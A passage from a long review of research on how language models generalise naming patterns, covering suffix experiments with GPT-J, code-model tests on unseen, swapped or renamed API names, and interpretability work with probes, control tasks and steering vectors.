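They then took adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two nouns, and measured confidence as the difference in log-probability between that noun and the missing one:

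$$\text{confidence} = \log P(\text{noun in the Pile}) - \log P(\text{missing noun})$$

GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occur more than 100 times than about nouns that occur up to 10 times, for all ten endings and with every prompt. If it were applying a rule, it would be equally confident about both groups. The effect was weakest for the most regular endings and grew as endings became more mixed. A measure of this mixing explained 75% of the variation in the effect.

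Analogy predicts this gradient. If all of a word's neighbours take -ness, a model working by analogy will choose -ness however well it remembers the word, but if the neighbours take different endings, its memory of that particular word matters more. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles none of the endings by rule.

That conclusion is too strong. Rule theories predict no frequency effect only because they assume that people don't memorize words a rule can produce. Nothing in a language model's training prevents it from memorizing such words. Training raises the probability of any string that appears often, so "selfishness" would become more probable even in a model that also had a rule for -ish. The test is evidence against a model that uses a rule instead of memory, but a model could use both. A model that combined probabilistic rules with memory might even show the same gradient.

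Made-up adjectives avoid this problem, since GPT-J can't have stored the answer. But for those with the regular endings, where a rule is most plausible, rules and analogy make the same predictions.

### One older model and two theories

The comparison covers only two theories, and neither describes GPT-J very well. The better one agreed with GPT-J on about seven in ten variable adjectives, compared with five in ten expected by chance. Heitmeier and colleagues survey many other models of word formation, including several kinds of neural network. Their own model maps between a word's form and its meaning without using stems or endings. Any of these might have matched GPT-J better than the two programs Hofmann and colleagues tried.

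Even the line between the two programs isn't sharp. Heitmeier and colleagues class the rule learner as exemplar-based, along with the analogical models, because it too works from a table of examples. The difference is that the rule learner generalises in advance and then uses only the rule, whereas the analogy model generalises only when given a new word. The distinction blurs in the same way when a count of how often `to_X` follows `read_X` turns into a convention.

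The study also compares only outputs, so it can't settle whether GPT-J has anything like an abstract convention for these suffixes. GPT-J contains no list of adjectives with distances between them, so "analogy" describes how it behaves and may not describe how it computes.

GPT-J dates from 2021, and the team's results for the newer GPT-4 are less clear. In a preprint of the study with the same title, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) report that for -ous, the best analogy model matched GPT-4 on 40 of the 50 adjectives and the best rule learner on 38. For -ive, they matched it on 25 and 24, which is no better than chance. Counting occurrences improved all these scores, so the evidence that GPT-4 depends on word frequency is stronger than the evidence that it uses analogy. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and nobody can repeat the full method on a model whose training text is secret.

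The team also asked 22 English speakers to choose between the two nouns. The analogy model that counts each word once came closest to their choices, matching the majority for 76% of the -ive adjectives and 64% of the -ous ones. GPT-J matched 63% and 50%, and GPT-4 only 44% and 40%. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that people generalise over distinct words, while language models depend too much on how often each word occurs.

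This comparison uses a weak standard, however, because the participants hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.096 for -ive and 0.054 for -ous. A model that disagrees with a narrow majority hasn't necessarily generalised badly. People also vary widely when they name functions.

Another of the team's experiments is closer to composed names. Among 2,835 rare English words, people rated those with recognisable parts, such as "precancellation", as more familiar than the others. GPT-J gave these words slightly lower probabilities than the rest, roughly in line with how often they occur in the Pile. Recognisable parts alone therefore don't seem to make a word probable for GPT-J, at least when the prompt gives no reason to expect it. In code, the prompt can give such a reason, as when a program that has just called `read_vorl` goes on to need `to_vorl`.

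### Later tests with made-up words

In a study first released in 2025, Pantelidou and colleagues gave six models and 160 people a wug test in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. They had to write the plurals of made-up nouns, 30 in each language. BERT, an older model, failed almost completely. The other models were about as accurate as people overall and significantly more accurate in English, partly because people made typing mistakes and misread the task.

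The team tested whether grammatical complexity or the number of speakers, a stand-in for the amount of training text, better predicted the models' accuracy. The number of speakers was the better predictor, with an AIC of 277.9 against 290.7 for complexity (AIC is a measure of fit, and lower is better). The models did best in Spanish and worst in Catalan, although the two languages are almost equally complex by the team's measure.

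The comparison covers only four languages, though, so many other differences between them could produce the same ranking. The complexity scores also cover each language's whole grammar, while the test covered only plurals. The best fit combined the two predictors and, oddly, implied that if two languages had similar numbers of speakers, the more complex one would be easier.

Even if more text leads to better plurals, this wouldn't distinguish rules from analogy. An analogy model needs examples to compare new words with, and a rule learner needs them to estimate which rules are reliable.

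The design also makes analogy easy. The team made each noun by changing the first consonant of a real one, such as "mucumber" from "cucumber", so a model could copy the real word's plural. One of the errors suggests that this happened. The team expected "sunguses" as the plural of "sungus", but some models and some people wrote "sungi", which follows the pattern of "fungus" and "fungi".

*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) examines a pattern that is harder to extend. In the Spanish verb *poner* ("to put"), the form *pongo* ("I put") shares the stem *pong-* with all the subjunctive forms, such as *ponga*. The other present-tense forms use *pon-*, as in *pones* ("you put"). Nothing obvious in sound or meaning explains why "I put" shares a stem with the subjunctive.

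The team trained five small transformers to produce a verb form, character by character, from two other forms of the same verb. In the most realistic condition, a tenth of the training verbs had the pattern. Three of the models received grammatical labels, such as "first person", without information about the labels' order. These three got 68–70% of forms right on real verbs they hadn't seen, compared with 53–59% for the other two, and their results showed the right grouping of forms.

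On 15 made-up verbs, the three models put the expected stem in 79–88% of subjunctive forms but in only 0–4% of the "I" forms. They extended a simpler pattern than the real one, using one stem for the subjunctive and another for everything else. In an earlier experiment, 107 Spanish speakers produced the expected stem more often in the "I" form (37%) than in the subjunctive (27–29%). The overall scores don't show this difference, since all five models beat the human average of 33%.

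The made-up verbs alternate consonants in ways that Spanish verbs don't, such as *bus-* with *but-*. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the models failed to extend the pattern or mishandled the unfamiliar sounds. Each model learned from only 232 verbs, so the result may not apply to large language models. But it shows that a model can handle a pattern correctly in real words it hasn't seen and still extend a different pattern to made-up words. Likewise, a model that writes `read_csv` and `to_csv` correctly hasn't necessarily learned the pandas pattern as a programmer would describe it.

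### From adjectives to API names

API names also mix regular and variable patterns. Within pandas, a rule and an analogy both predict `to_vorl`, but across libraries the choice between `to_` and `write_` is less settled. Hofmann and colleagues' method could distinguish rules from analogy only in API names with variable patterns like this one.

Their finding about frequency probably applies to API names too. When ChatGPT wrote `imread` for momojo's library, the frequency of that name had apparently outweighed the verb-first pattern that many different names share, much as "manipulativeness" outweighed the other words in -lative. A model that relies on how often a name occurs would tend to follow the most popular libraries even where most libraries name things differently.

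The comparison becomes weak when the meaning of names matters. The suffixes -ity and -ness mean nearly the same thing, so choosing the wrong one rarely misleads anybody, but choosing the wrong conversion prefix in Rust can mislead programmers about how much work a conversion involves. Made-up adjectives have no meaning, and the GCM compares only their sounds. For API names, sound and spelling can be poor guides to which remembered case is relevant. For example, "sas" is spelled more like "sql" than like "stata", but SAS is closer to Stata in function.

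Analogy can apply to meaning as well as form. In *The semantics of derivational morphology*, Plag, Kawaletz and colleagues (2021) applied an analogical model to the meanings of derived words. The model predicted those meanings quite accurately, and both broad and narrow generalisations emerged without anyone writing rules.

Systematic names may also be easier to extend than ordinary words. In *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure*, researchers gave GPT-3.5 examples from invented languages and asked it to label new meanings. Its labels were more systematic when the language built its words from meaningful parts. Libraries like pandas build names this way, and the program a model is completing often contains examples of them, whereas GPT-J had to rely on what it had learned in training.

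The number of options also differs. GPT-J chose between two nouns that the researchers supplied, while a model inventing a function name has to generate the words itself. A method that predicts which of two endings a model prefers does little to explain why it would write `get_latest_upgrade_details` rather than any of the dozens of other acceptable names.

Finally, some people who design API names write down the rules they follow. A model trained on Rust's guidelines has seen explicit rules as well as many examples, and it could learn from either. The experiments with made-up words tested what models did with examples, so they can't show whether a model also follows written rules from its training data.

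## What do models do with names they have never seen or that have been changed?

Made-up adjectives are only a stand-in for API names, but researchers have also tested models on code. They hide part of a name, use private code, change the names in a program or give the model an unfamiliar library. Most of the models they tested date from 2020 to 2024, so current models may do much better. The scores are hard to interpret, for reasons that apply to newer models too.

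### Filling a gap in an API name

*Pop Quiz! Do Pre-trained Code Models Possess Knowledge of Correct API Names?* (Zhuo, Du and colleagues, 2023) turns full API names such as `numpy.linalg.multi_dot` into a *cloze test*, in which a model fills in a blank. (NumPy is Python's main library for numerical arrays, and `linalg` is short for linear algebra.) Each question hides one token. For example, the answer to `numpy.[?]alg.multi_dot` is "lin". The hidden token is the first or last in a dot-separated part of the name, or the whole part if it is a single token.

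The team collected 79,754 different API names from public Python projects. They counted an answer as right if the model's most probable token matched the missing one. The best model, a version of CodeBERT with extra training on Python, filled 29.35% of the blanks in function calls correctly. CodeBERT is a small model from 2020 whose training included this kind of blank-filling.

Because the training data was public, the team could also compare names that three of the models had seen in training with names from libraries they had never seen:

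| Model | Calls, seen | Calls, unseen | Imports, seen | Imports, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 23.96% | 21.54% | 26.49% | 20.46% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 26.00% | 21.86% | 30.99% | 22.37% |
| PLBART | 2.83% | 2.00% | 3.64% | 2.17% |

Zhuo and colleagues interpret the small gap for calls as a sign of strong generalisation. The gap was wider for import lines such as `from numpy.linalg import multi_dot`, where GraphCodeBERT lost more than a quarter of its score. But even the small gap for calls is only weak evidence that the models learned naming conventions.

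One reason is that the unseen names are made of familiar parts. Of the 1,288 different answers in the unseen call quizzes, 1,257 (97.59%) were also answers in the seen ones. (The paper swaps the totals for the two sets, but the percentage makes clear which is which.) A model that knew only which tokens are common in API names would keep much of its score on unseen libraries.

The visible part of a name also helps a model guess the missing part. In `np.[?]ccos(`, where the full name is `arccos` (inverse cosine), GraphCodeBERT gave "ar" a probability of 94%. Few other tokens make sense before "ccos", so a table of short character sequences could also fill the blank. The study tested only neural networks, so it has no n-gram model's score for comparison.

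The full forms of the "seen" names may also have been rare in the training text, which consisted of single functions without the import lines above them. A function usually contains the short form `np.load`, while the quiz used `numpy.load`. If the full forms were rare, the comparison would understate how much the models benefit from memory.

The wrong answers are more relevant to invented names than the right ones, and some of them are good names. In one quiz, the model had to fill in the start of `[?]_installed(` in a module of callbacks, and the correct answer was "git". The Python version of CodeBERT ranked "check" first. `check_installed` is arguably the more regular name, because function names usually begin with a verb. In another quiz, the answer was "Pass", for `PassThrough`, and the model ranked "pass" higher, which is the right word with the wrong capitalization. The test counts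 both answers as errors, so it doesn't measure how often a model completes a name plausibly.

### Misleading abbreviations

Python programmers often give a library a short *alias* when they import it. After `import numpy as np`, they can write `np.load`. Zhuo and colleagues replaced these aliases with ones that belong to other modules, producing lines such as `import numpy as simplejson`. The Python version of CodeBERT then scored 20.35%, down from 24.17%. On a sample of the quizzes, GPT-3.5-turbo's score fell from 26.8% to 24.3%.

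The team describes the models as robust to the change. A model could get this result by using the import line to work out what the alias stands for, which would require understanding how aliases work, or by ignoring the alias and relying on the rest of the name. For `[?]_installed(`, the Python version of CodeBERT incorrectly predicted "check" with both the normal and the misleading alias.

The probabilities changed more than the scores. When `np` became `simplejson`, GraphCodeBERT still ranked "ar" first for `arccos`, but the probability of "ar" fell from 94% to 28%. The import line still named NumPy, so the probability would have fallen little if the model had relied on that line. Much of the original 94% must have come from the association between "np" and NumPy's functions.

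### Names that a model cannot have learned

Private code can test how models handle unfamiliar names, because a model can't have learned names that were never public. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, took 200 code snippets from an internal Huawei project. Half needed a call to a public library and half a call to the project's own code. Four open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters made errors in 12.75% of the public calls and 85.25% of the project-specific ones.

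The team counted a call as wrong if either its name or its parameters were invalid, so these figures don't exactly measure how often the models invented names. The prompt also contained only the snippet, so the models often couldn't find out what the project called its functions. The gap therefore shows how much the models relied on having seen a name before. CloudAPIBench gave a similar result for common and rare cloud functions.

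The models also guessed some unfamiliar names correctly. Chen and colleagues built a second test from 98 public Java projects started between mid-2023 and mid-2024, after the training data of many code models ends. Given only the unfinished function, six models wrote the right name in 25% to 42% of cases. Some of these names may have appeared earlier in the same function. Others are easy to guess, such as `getAgents` for a method that returns a set of agents. As with packages, error counts leave out guesses that happen to match a real name.

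Wrong guesses can be close to the right code. *De-Hallucinator* (Eghbali, 2024) gives the example of a function that searches a collection of documents and returns the most relevant. The project has a function called `relevance` for ranking them. CodeGen, an open code model, sorted the documents in the right direction and kept the right number, but ranked them by `x.score`, which didn't exist. In a sample of 50 functions from public Python projects, a later version of CodeGen failed on 37, and in 22 of these its code lacked at least one API call that the real code used.

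Eghbali's software uses a model's incorrect code to search for the real API names. It compares each line the model has written with the project's functions, adds the most similar functions to the prompt and asks the model again. This raised the share of exactly correct API calls from 8.3% to 13.4% for the later CodeGen. But the model's code often didn't resemble the right function closely enough to help. In a hand-checked sample with 22 to 25 API calls per model, the software found the right function for only two to six.

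### Whose convention do the wrong names follow?

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Eghbali measured whether the wrong names followed the project's own convention or a general one. The few examples they published suggest that the models fell back on general conventions and on other libraries.

Chen and colleagues describe a Java class called `Reaction`, in which `setReact` stores whether a character will react and `willReact` reads the value back. Java programmers usually start the name of a method that reads a value with `get`, or with `is` if the value is true or false. A model that had only the unfinished function wrote `isReacting`, which follows that convention but doesn't exist.

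The team then added a similar piece of code from the project to the prompt, which included the line `reaction.setReact(willReact)`, where `willReact` is a variable. This time the model wrote `getReact`, the usual partner of `setReact`, much as a model that had read `read_vorl` might write `to_vorl`. A cache of recent words would have favoured `willReact`, which was in the prompt and would have been correct. Simple counts with a cache can't easily explain the model's choice, but either an analogy with remembered pairs of `set` and `get` methods or an abstract convention can.

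Eghbali gives an example that looks more like borrowing. When GPT-3.5-turbo had to write a test for a JavaScript library's *deque*, a list that programs can extend at either end, it used `push_front`, `push_back`, `pop_front` and `pop_back`. The standard C++ deque has methods with exactly these names, but the JavaScript library has `pushFront`. The borrowed names also break the usual JavaScript format, so following that convention would have moved the model towards the right answer. Like `imread`, these names seem to come from memory of a well-known library.

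After the software added `pushFront` to the prompt, the model used it correctly. Its new test called only methods that were now in the prompt, so the model never had to extend the pattern to `pushBack`. We therefore can't tell whether the model had picked up the library's format or just copied a name.

### Swapping the names of familiar functions

A model can also have trouble with familiar names if their meanings change. In Python, `len` returns the length of something and `print` displays it. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two, so the rest of the program has to use `print` to get a length.

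Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, placed a swap of this kind before each of 1,000 real Python functions. They compared the probability each model gave to the original code, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability it gave to a version that accounted for the swap. Every model gave the original code the higher probability for every function.

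In three of the seven model families, OPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, larger models preferred the wrong code more strongly than smaller ones did. The CodeGen and FLAN-T5 families showed no clear trend, and the larger of the two Codex models had a weaker preference for the wrong code than the smaller one. Four chat models were also shown both versions and asked which was correct. Anthropic's models chose correctly in 10–18% of cases and OpenAI's in less than 4%, although guessing would give about 50%.

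Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the models relied on shortcuts, mostly associations between words, and lacked a deep understanding of Python. The result shows that a familiar name outweighed an explicit statement in the prompt. But the original functions were public on GitHub, so the models may have memorised some of them, and larger models tend to memorise more. Memorisation would favour the wrong answer regardless of how well the models understood Python.

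The test also provides little evidence about whether the models had learned naming conventions, because what they failed to do was update a name's meaning for one program. A model that strongly associates `len` with length would be unlikely to choose `print` to measure a list, and the stronger the association, the more the swap could mislead it.

No one seems to have published a repeat of this test on models from 2025 or 2026. Models have become much better at programming since 2023, so the old scores aren't a reason to assume that current models would fail.

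### Changing the names in a program

Renaming variables normally doesn't change what a program does, so a model that relied only on the program's logic would give the same answers afterwards. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested an older model that suggests names for functions based on their code. It correctly suggested "sort" for a sorting function, but suggested "open" when they renamed the variable `arr` to `f`.

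The likely reason, according to Gao and colleagues, is that programmers often use `f` for a file in functions that open files. Here, a model built to produce names is relying on surface statistics. Replacing all the names in a program with placeholders such as `VAR_0` also lowered the model's scores, by 13.26% for Java and 30.18% for Python. So the names around a function helped the model name it but also caused mistakes.

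The team tried to separate the two effects by training a model to make one prediction from the names alone and others that used the rest of the code, then subtracting the names-only prediction from the total. For CodeBERT, this improved function naming by 37.9% on programs with randomly changed names but by only 0.5% on ordinary programs. Relying on names did little harm on ordinary code, because the names around a function usually suit what it does.

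Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, gave models the same programs with several kinds of names, including placeholders and names taken from an unrelated program. The models generally did worse as the names became less informative or misleading. With misleading names, their answers often moved towards what the names suggested, so the errors weren't only due to the code being unusual. Names mattered less when models had to work out a value's type from evidence elsewhere in the code.

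Although this study is from September 2026, its larger models include GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, which are much older. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) covers a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to reconstruct programs that had been deliberately made hard to read, and it kept names that were plausible but wrong. The paper is a case study of one model, and keeping a name doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the code, since programmers also tend to keep the names when they rewrite someone else's code.

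These studies mostly test how models interpret names, but they also matter for how models invent names. A model can build a fitting API name from nearby names, as CodeGemma did from a comment, but only if the programmer chose those names well. If `read_vorl` were called `func3` and the comments didn't mention Vorl, the model would have nothing from which to derive `to_vorl`.

### Made-up libraries

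Renaming a whole library comes close to testing a model on invented names. In *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022) turned pandas into a made-up library called Monkey and changed the names in 101 pandas problems to match. For example, `DataFrame` became `KnowledgeFrame`. Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, solved 18.88% of the original problems on the first attempt but only 1.47% of the renamed ones without documentation for Monkey.

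This fall looks like evidence that Codex had merely memorised pandas, but the new names make that hard to judge. The conversion list in *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023) includes these examples:

| Name in pandas | Name in Monkey |
|---|---|
| `isnull` | `ifnull` |
| `dropna` | `sipna` |
| `merge` | `unioner` |
| `min` | `get_min` |
| `tail` | `last_tail` |
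| `value_counts` | `counts_value_num` |

No naming convention connects `merge` to `unioner` or `dropna` to `sipna`, so even a programmer who understood pandas perfectly would fail to guess the new names. The test shows that Codex couldn't write names it had no way to know. Testing whether a model can follow a new convention requires a made-up library whose names form a pattern.

Zan and colleagues also put documentation in the prompt. The 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen solved 0.95% of the Monkey problems without it and 2.14% with descriptions of exactly the functions each problem needed. A model that small had little ability to use documentation, so we can infer almost nothing about current models from the result.

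### When the documentation is in the prompt

More recent tests use real libraries that are too new for the models to have learned. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, chose two Python libraries first released in 2024, ndonnx and numba-cuda, in versions from December 2025 and February 2026. They gave each model the full specification of every function that a task required. On numba-cuda, this raised the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V3 solved on the first attempt from 29.95% to 39.04%. (Some tasks were solvable without the library, which is why the first figure isn't zero.)

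The models therefore had all the right names and still failed most of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that they failed largely because they didn't call a required function or called it incorrectly. In one example, a model called `ndonnx.where` with one argument instead of three. In another, it passed ordinary data to `ndonnx.multiply`, which needs at least one ndonnx array.

NumPy also has functions called `where` and `multiply`, and both calls would have been valid there. The model may therefore have used the old behaviour of a familiar name even though the prompt described a new one. The swapped Python functions caused the same kind of mistake. But these are single examples from DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, an older and fairly small model, and it could have overlooked part of the specification.

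Documentation in the prompt doesn't always stop a model from inventing names, either. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 200 practice problems with solutions while it had the complete documentation of ndonnx. Of these, 46% contained obvious runtime errors, often because they called nonexistent functions or misused real ones. In the Huawei project, the error rate for project-specific calls still averaged 44% when the prompt listed valid APIs.

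More context reduced errors in the Java test by Chen and colleagues. For calls in the first half of a function, the models' average error rate was about 70% when the prompt contained only the unfinished function. It fell to about 29% when the prompt also described the related files and listed the methods available at that point, and to about 17% when the software also blocked any token that would lead to an invalid name.

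### Learning from the prompt and learning in training

A model that writes `pushFront` after reading it in the prompt has learned the name from the prompt, and it loses that knowledge when the next conversation begins. Its use of the name could show that training gave it a general ability to pick up new patterns. A model that writes `to_parquet` with no documentation must rely on what it learned in training, so its use of that name could show that it learned a naming convention there.

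The two sources can also lead to different names, as they could in the private library with `dump_csv` and `dump_json`. If the user wants a Vorl file, a model that writes `dump_vorl` has extended the pattern in the prompt, while one that writes `to_vorl` has applied the pandas pattern from training. Both names are plausible, but they are evidence of different abilities.

In their documentation tests, Zan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues put every function that a task needs in the prompt, so a model never has to work out a missing name from the library's naming pattern. The scores therefore don't show whether the model has noticed how the library forms its names. A high score would show that it can find and copy names, and a low score may reflect trouble with arguments or with combining several functions.

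Zhang and colleagues also trained each model further on practice problems it had written for a library, using only those that passed automatic checks. This raised the scores of three small models by 13.53 to 31.66 percentage points across the two libraries. Putting full specifications in the prompt had raised the first-attempt scores of two of these models on numba-cuda by only 4.97 and 7.38 points.

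For small models, practice in training can help more than perfect documentation. *Learning from Execution* (2026) suggests that this is because a model that only reads the documentation treats the library as new each time it writes a program. But the practice problems contained the library's real names, so the trained models could have memorised them. To show that they had learned the library's convention, they would have to name a function that appeared in neither the documentation nor the practice problems.

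## Have naming conventions been found inside models?

Nobody seems to have found an abstract naming convention inside a language model yet. The tests described so far looked only at what models write. To look for a convention directly, researchers have to record a model's internal activity and then alter it.

Researchers have found related information inside models, such as what a variable does in a program, which library a model tends to use and whether a name is familiar. How strong the evidence is for each finding depends on the method.

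### Reading a convention with a probe

A transformer computes a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, for each token and revises it layer by layer. The model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) has 29 such lists per token, each with 2,048 numbers. A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the text from these numbers.

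Suppose the property is whether the current file uses snake_case. The researcher collects files in snake_case and camelCase, stops the model just before it would write a new function name, and saves the hidden state $h$. A linear probe then computes

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

and predicts snake_case if the score is positive. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. If the probe is right about 95% of files that it wasn't trained on, the hidden state contains information about the file's format, and a weighted sum is enough to extract it.

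But the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the format. If the snake_case files were all in Python and the camelCase files all in Java, it would only need to detect the language. Even within one language, snake_case files contain many underscores, so the probe could identify the format from a hidden state that kept a rough record of recent characters.

Researchers therefore compare probes with simpler predictors. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests, before the model had written any of it, with an AUC of 0.881. AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, perhaps because harder tasks take longer to describe. A probe for snake_case would be compared with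 a predictor that only counts underscores in the last few lines.

### Checking what the probe learned by itself

A powerful probe can also learn a task that the model itself never learned. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this, the *control task*, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives each distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The model can't have learned these random labels, so any success must come from the probe memorising which word has which label.

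A control task for the snake_case test would assign a random label, A or B, to each distinct word at which the researcher stops the model. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If the probe scored 95% on snake_case and 60% on the random labels, its selectivity would be 35 points. If it scored 90% on the random labels, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and the researcher could infer little about the model from the 95%. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes labelled parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks and were more selective.

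*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it must always have the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. Random labels may not isolate the probe's own contribution, because a hidden state that identifies the word also makes its label easy to look up.

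A good control result wouldn't settle the snake_case question either, because the underscores could still explain the finding. They are a real property of the text, and the model may record them without using them to choose the format of the next name.

### Changing the state

To find out whether a model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene. One way is to average the hidden states from the snake_case files, subtract the average from the camelCase files, and call the difference $v$. While the model completes a new camelCase file, the researcher adds a multiple of it to the hidden state:

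$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If the model now writes `read_vorl` instead of `readVorl`, the change affected how it formats names. Adding a random vector of the same size tests whether any change of that size would have the same effect.

Even this could mislead, because the direction $v$ might simply make underscores more likely everywhere, including in comments and other places where they don't belong. To count as a convention, the direction should change the format of all kinds of names, including new ones, and leave the rest of the program working.

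A failed probe doesn't prove that there is nothing to find. A *function vector* is a direction that researchers extract from a model as it processes examples of a task in its prompt. Adding the vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites Nadaf's study of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, a function vector steered the output even though three methods of reading the answer from the hidden states all failed.

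Function vectors are relevant to names because they can carry a pattern from a few examples to a new item. If a vector taken from `dump_csv` and `dump_json` also produced `dump_vorl`, it would come close to representing an abstract convention. Nadaf's result shows that such a vector could exist even if a probe missed it.

### Probes on names and variables

A task in *INSPECT* (2023), Karmakar and Robbes's set of tests for models of code, comes closest to probing for a naming convention. The model receives a single name without surrounding code, and a probe has to classify the name as that of a package, class, method or variable. The paper notes that conventions tie a name's format to its role. In Java, for example, class names normally start with a capital letter and method names don't.

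But the capital letter is in the input, so a probe could succeed even if the hidden state recorded only the spelling. The task also concerns names that a model reads, and a model might keep enough information to recognise a class name without using it to write one.

In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (October 2026), Vasson, Ognev and colleagues looked for a different property inside models, the *roles* of variables. For example, a "stepper" moves through a predictable series of values, and a "gatherer" accumulates a total. Roles aren't naming conventions, but programmers often choose names to suit them, such as `i` for a stepper and `total` for a gatherer. If models represent roles, they have part of what the last layer of naming structure requires, which is the link between a name and what the code does.

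The team labelled variables automatically in 126,926 files and tested five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. For each of 11 roles, they used a probe to distinguish variables with the role from similar variables without it. The average AUC across roles was between 0.906 and 0.913, depending on the model.

The probes' scores hardly depended on the variable's name. Replacing the names with neutral ones in a subset of the test lowered the scores by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, and they remained at least 0.878. A classifier that saw only the name fell from 0.602 to 0.492, which is no better than guessing. Another classifier, which used short character sequences from the preceding code much as an n-gram model does, fell from 0.740 to 0.723. Roles were therefore easier to read from the hidden states than from these simple statistics, though other names and comments remained in the code.

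The team also edited programs so that a variable lost its role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for the character sequences. But they still classified 68% to 71% of the edited variables as having the old role.

### From reading roles to changing them

Vasson and colleagues then tried to change the roles in three of the models. They used *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break a hidden state into thousands of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Adding a feature linked to a role should make the model write code that uses a variable in that role, and removing the feature should make the role disappear.

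Removing features often eliminated the role but usually broke the program. In the largest model, the role disappeared in 131 of 187 cases, and the code passed its tests in only 15 of those. In the smallest model, adding a feature produced the missing role at most 19% of the time. Role changes that left the program working were 0.9 to 3.7 percentage points more common than with random features, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

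So a probe can detect a property well even when changing the features linked to it doesn't precisely control the output. The models may use roles in a way that one feature can't capture, or the information may have little effect on what they write. The same could be true of snake_case. A probe with an AUC of 0.91 would be a good reason to try an intervention, but it wouldn't show whether the model uses the convention.

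Vasson and colleagues also summarise earlier studies, including one from 2022 by Troshin and Chirkova. They used probes to read properties of names and syntax from code models, but the probes were less successful at detecting whether two programs do the same thing. This is also evidence about what can be read from a model rather than what the model uses.

### What interventions on libraries change

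Two studies altered how models use particular libraries. One of them, *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (Haider, Farooq and colleagues, 2024), examined the *feed-forward layers* of two models with 2.7 billion parameters. These layers work somewhat like a memory. Each has many *keys*, which respond to patterns in the input, and when a key responds, the layer adds that key's *value* to the hidden state. The team found keys for keywords and n-grams in earlier layers, and keys for more abstract things, such as iterators (code that goes through the items of a collection), in later layers.

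The team then identified the keys that responded most strongly to code mentioning a chosen library, such as NumPy, and switched them off. The models became noticeably worse at predicting code for that library, but barely worse at predicting other code. This is evidence that the models use stored knowledge about a particular library. It fits a model that recalls names at least as well as one that follows a convention.

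Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, changed which library a model chose. They calculated a direction for each side of five pairs, including PyTorch and TensorFlow (two libraries for machine learning), by subtracting average hidden states as in the snake_case example. Adding a library's direction shifted three open models towards that library when the prompt mentioned neither. In CodeGemma-7B the shift was often almost complete, and in many cases the direction overrode a request for the other library. Adding the direction too strongly made the output repetitive or incomplete.

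The researchers showed that a single direction can influence which API a model uses. But an AI judge only checked which library the code belonged to, not how the model formed names. One of the five pairs was NumPy and CuPy, and CuPy deliberately copies most of NumPy's function names, so a model can switch between them with few changes to those names. The direction may also work like a mention of the library in the prompt, since the team calculated it from prompts that asked for one library or the other. A model steered toward TensorFlow could then recall TensorFlow's names, just as it could if the prompt mentioned TensorFlow.

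### A small model that tracks a robot

The strongest evidence that a code model can learn more than strings comes from a much simpler setting. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) used Karel, a teaching language in which a program moves a robot around a grid. They trained a transformer from scratch on 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands. Five pairs of grids preceded each program, showing the world before and after it ran. The training text never showed the states in between.

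By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks. As the model wrote, probes used its hidden state to predict the robot's direction, its position and whether it faced an obstacle. The most powerful probe reached 82.3% on a combined measure of the three. In the second half of training, the probes improved closely in step with the model's ability to write correct programs.

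One objection is that the hidden state might store only a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to carry them out. Jin and Rinard call this the *syntactic record* hypothesis. An ordinary control task can't test it, because a probe that had learned to carry out the commands would fail on random labels too.

They therefore kept the hidden states and changed what the commands meant. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In another, every command got a new meaning, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for instance. They then trained new probes to predict where the robot would be under the new meanings. If the hidden states held only a list of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones. They did worse:

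| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small neural network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Larger neural network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

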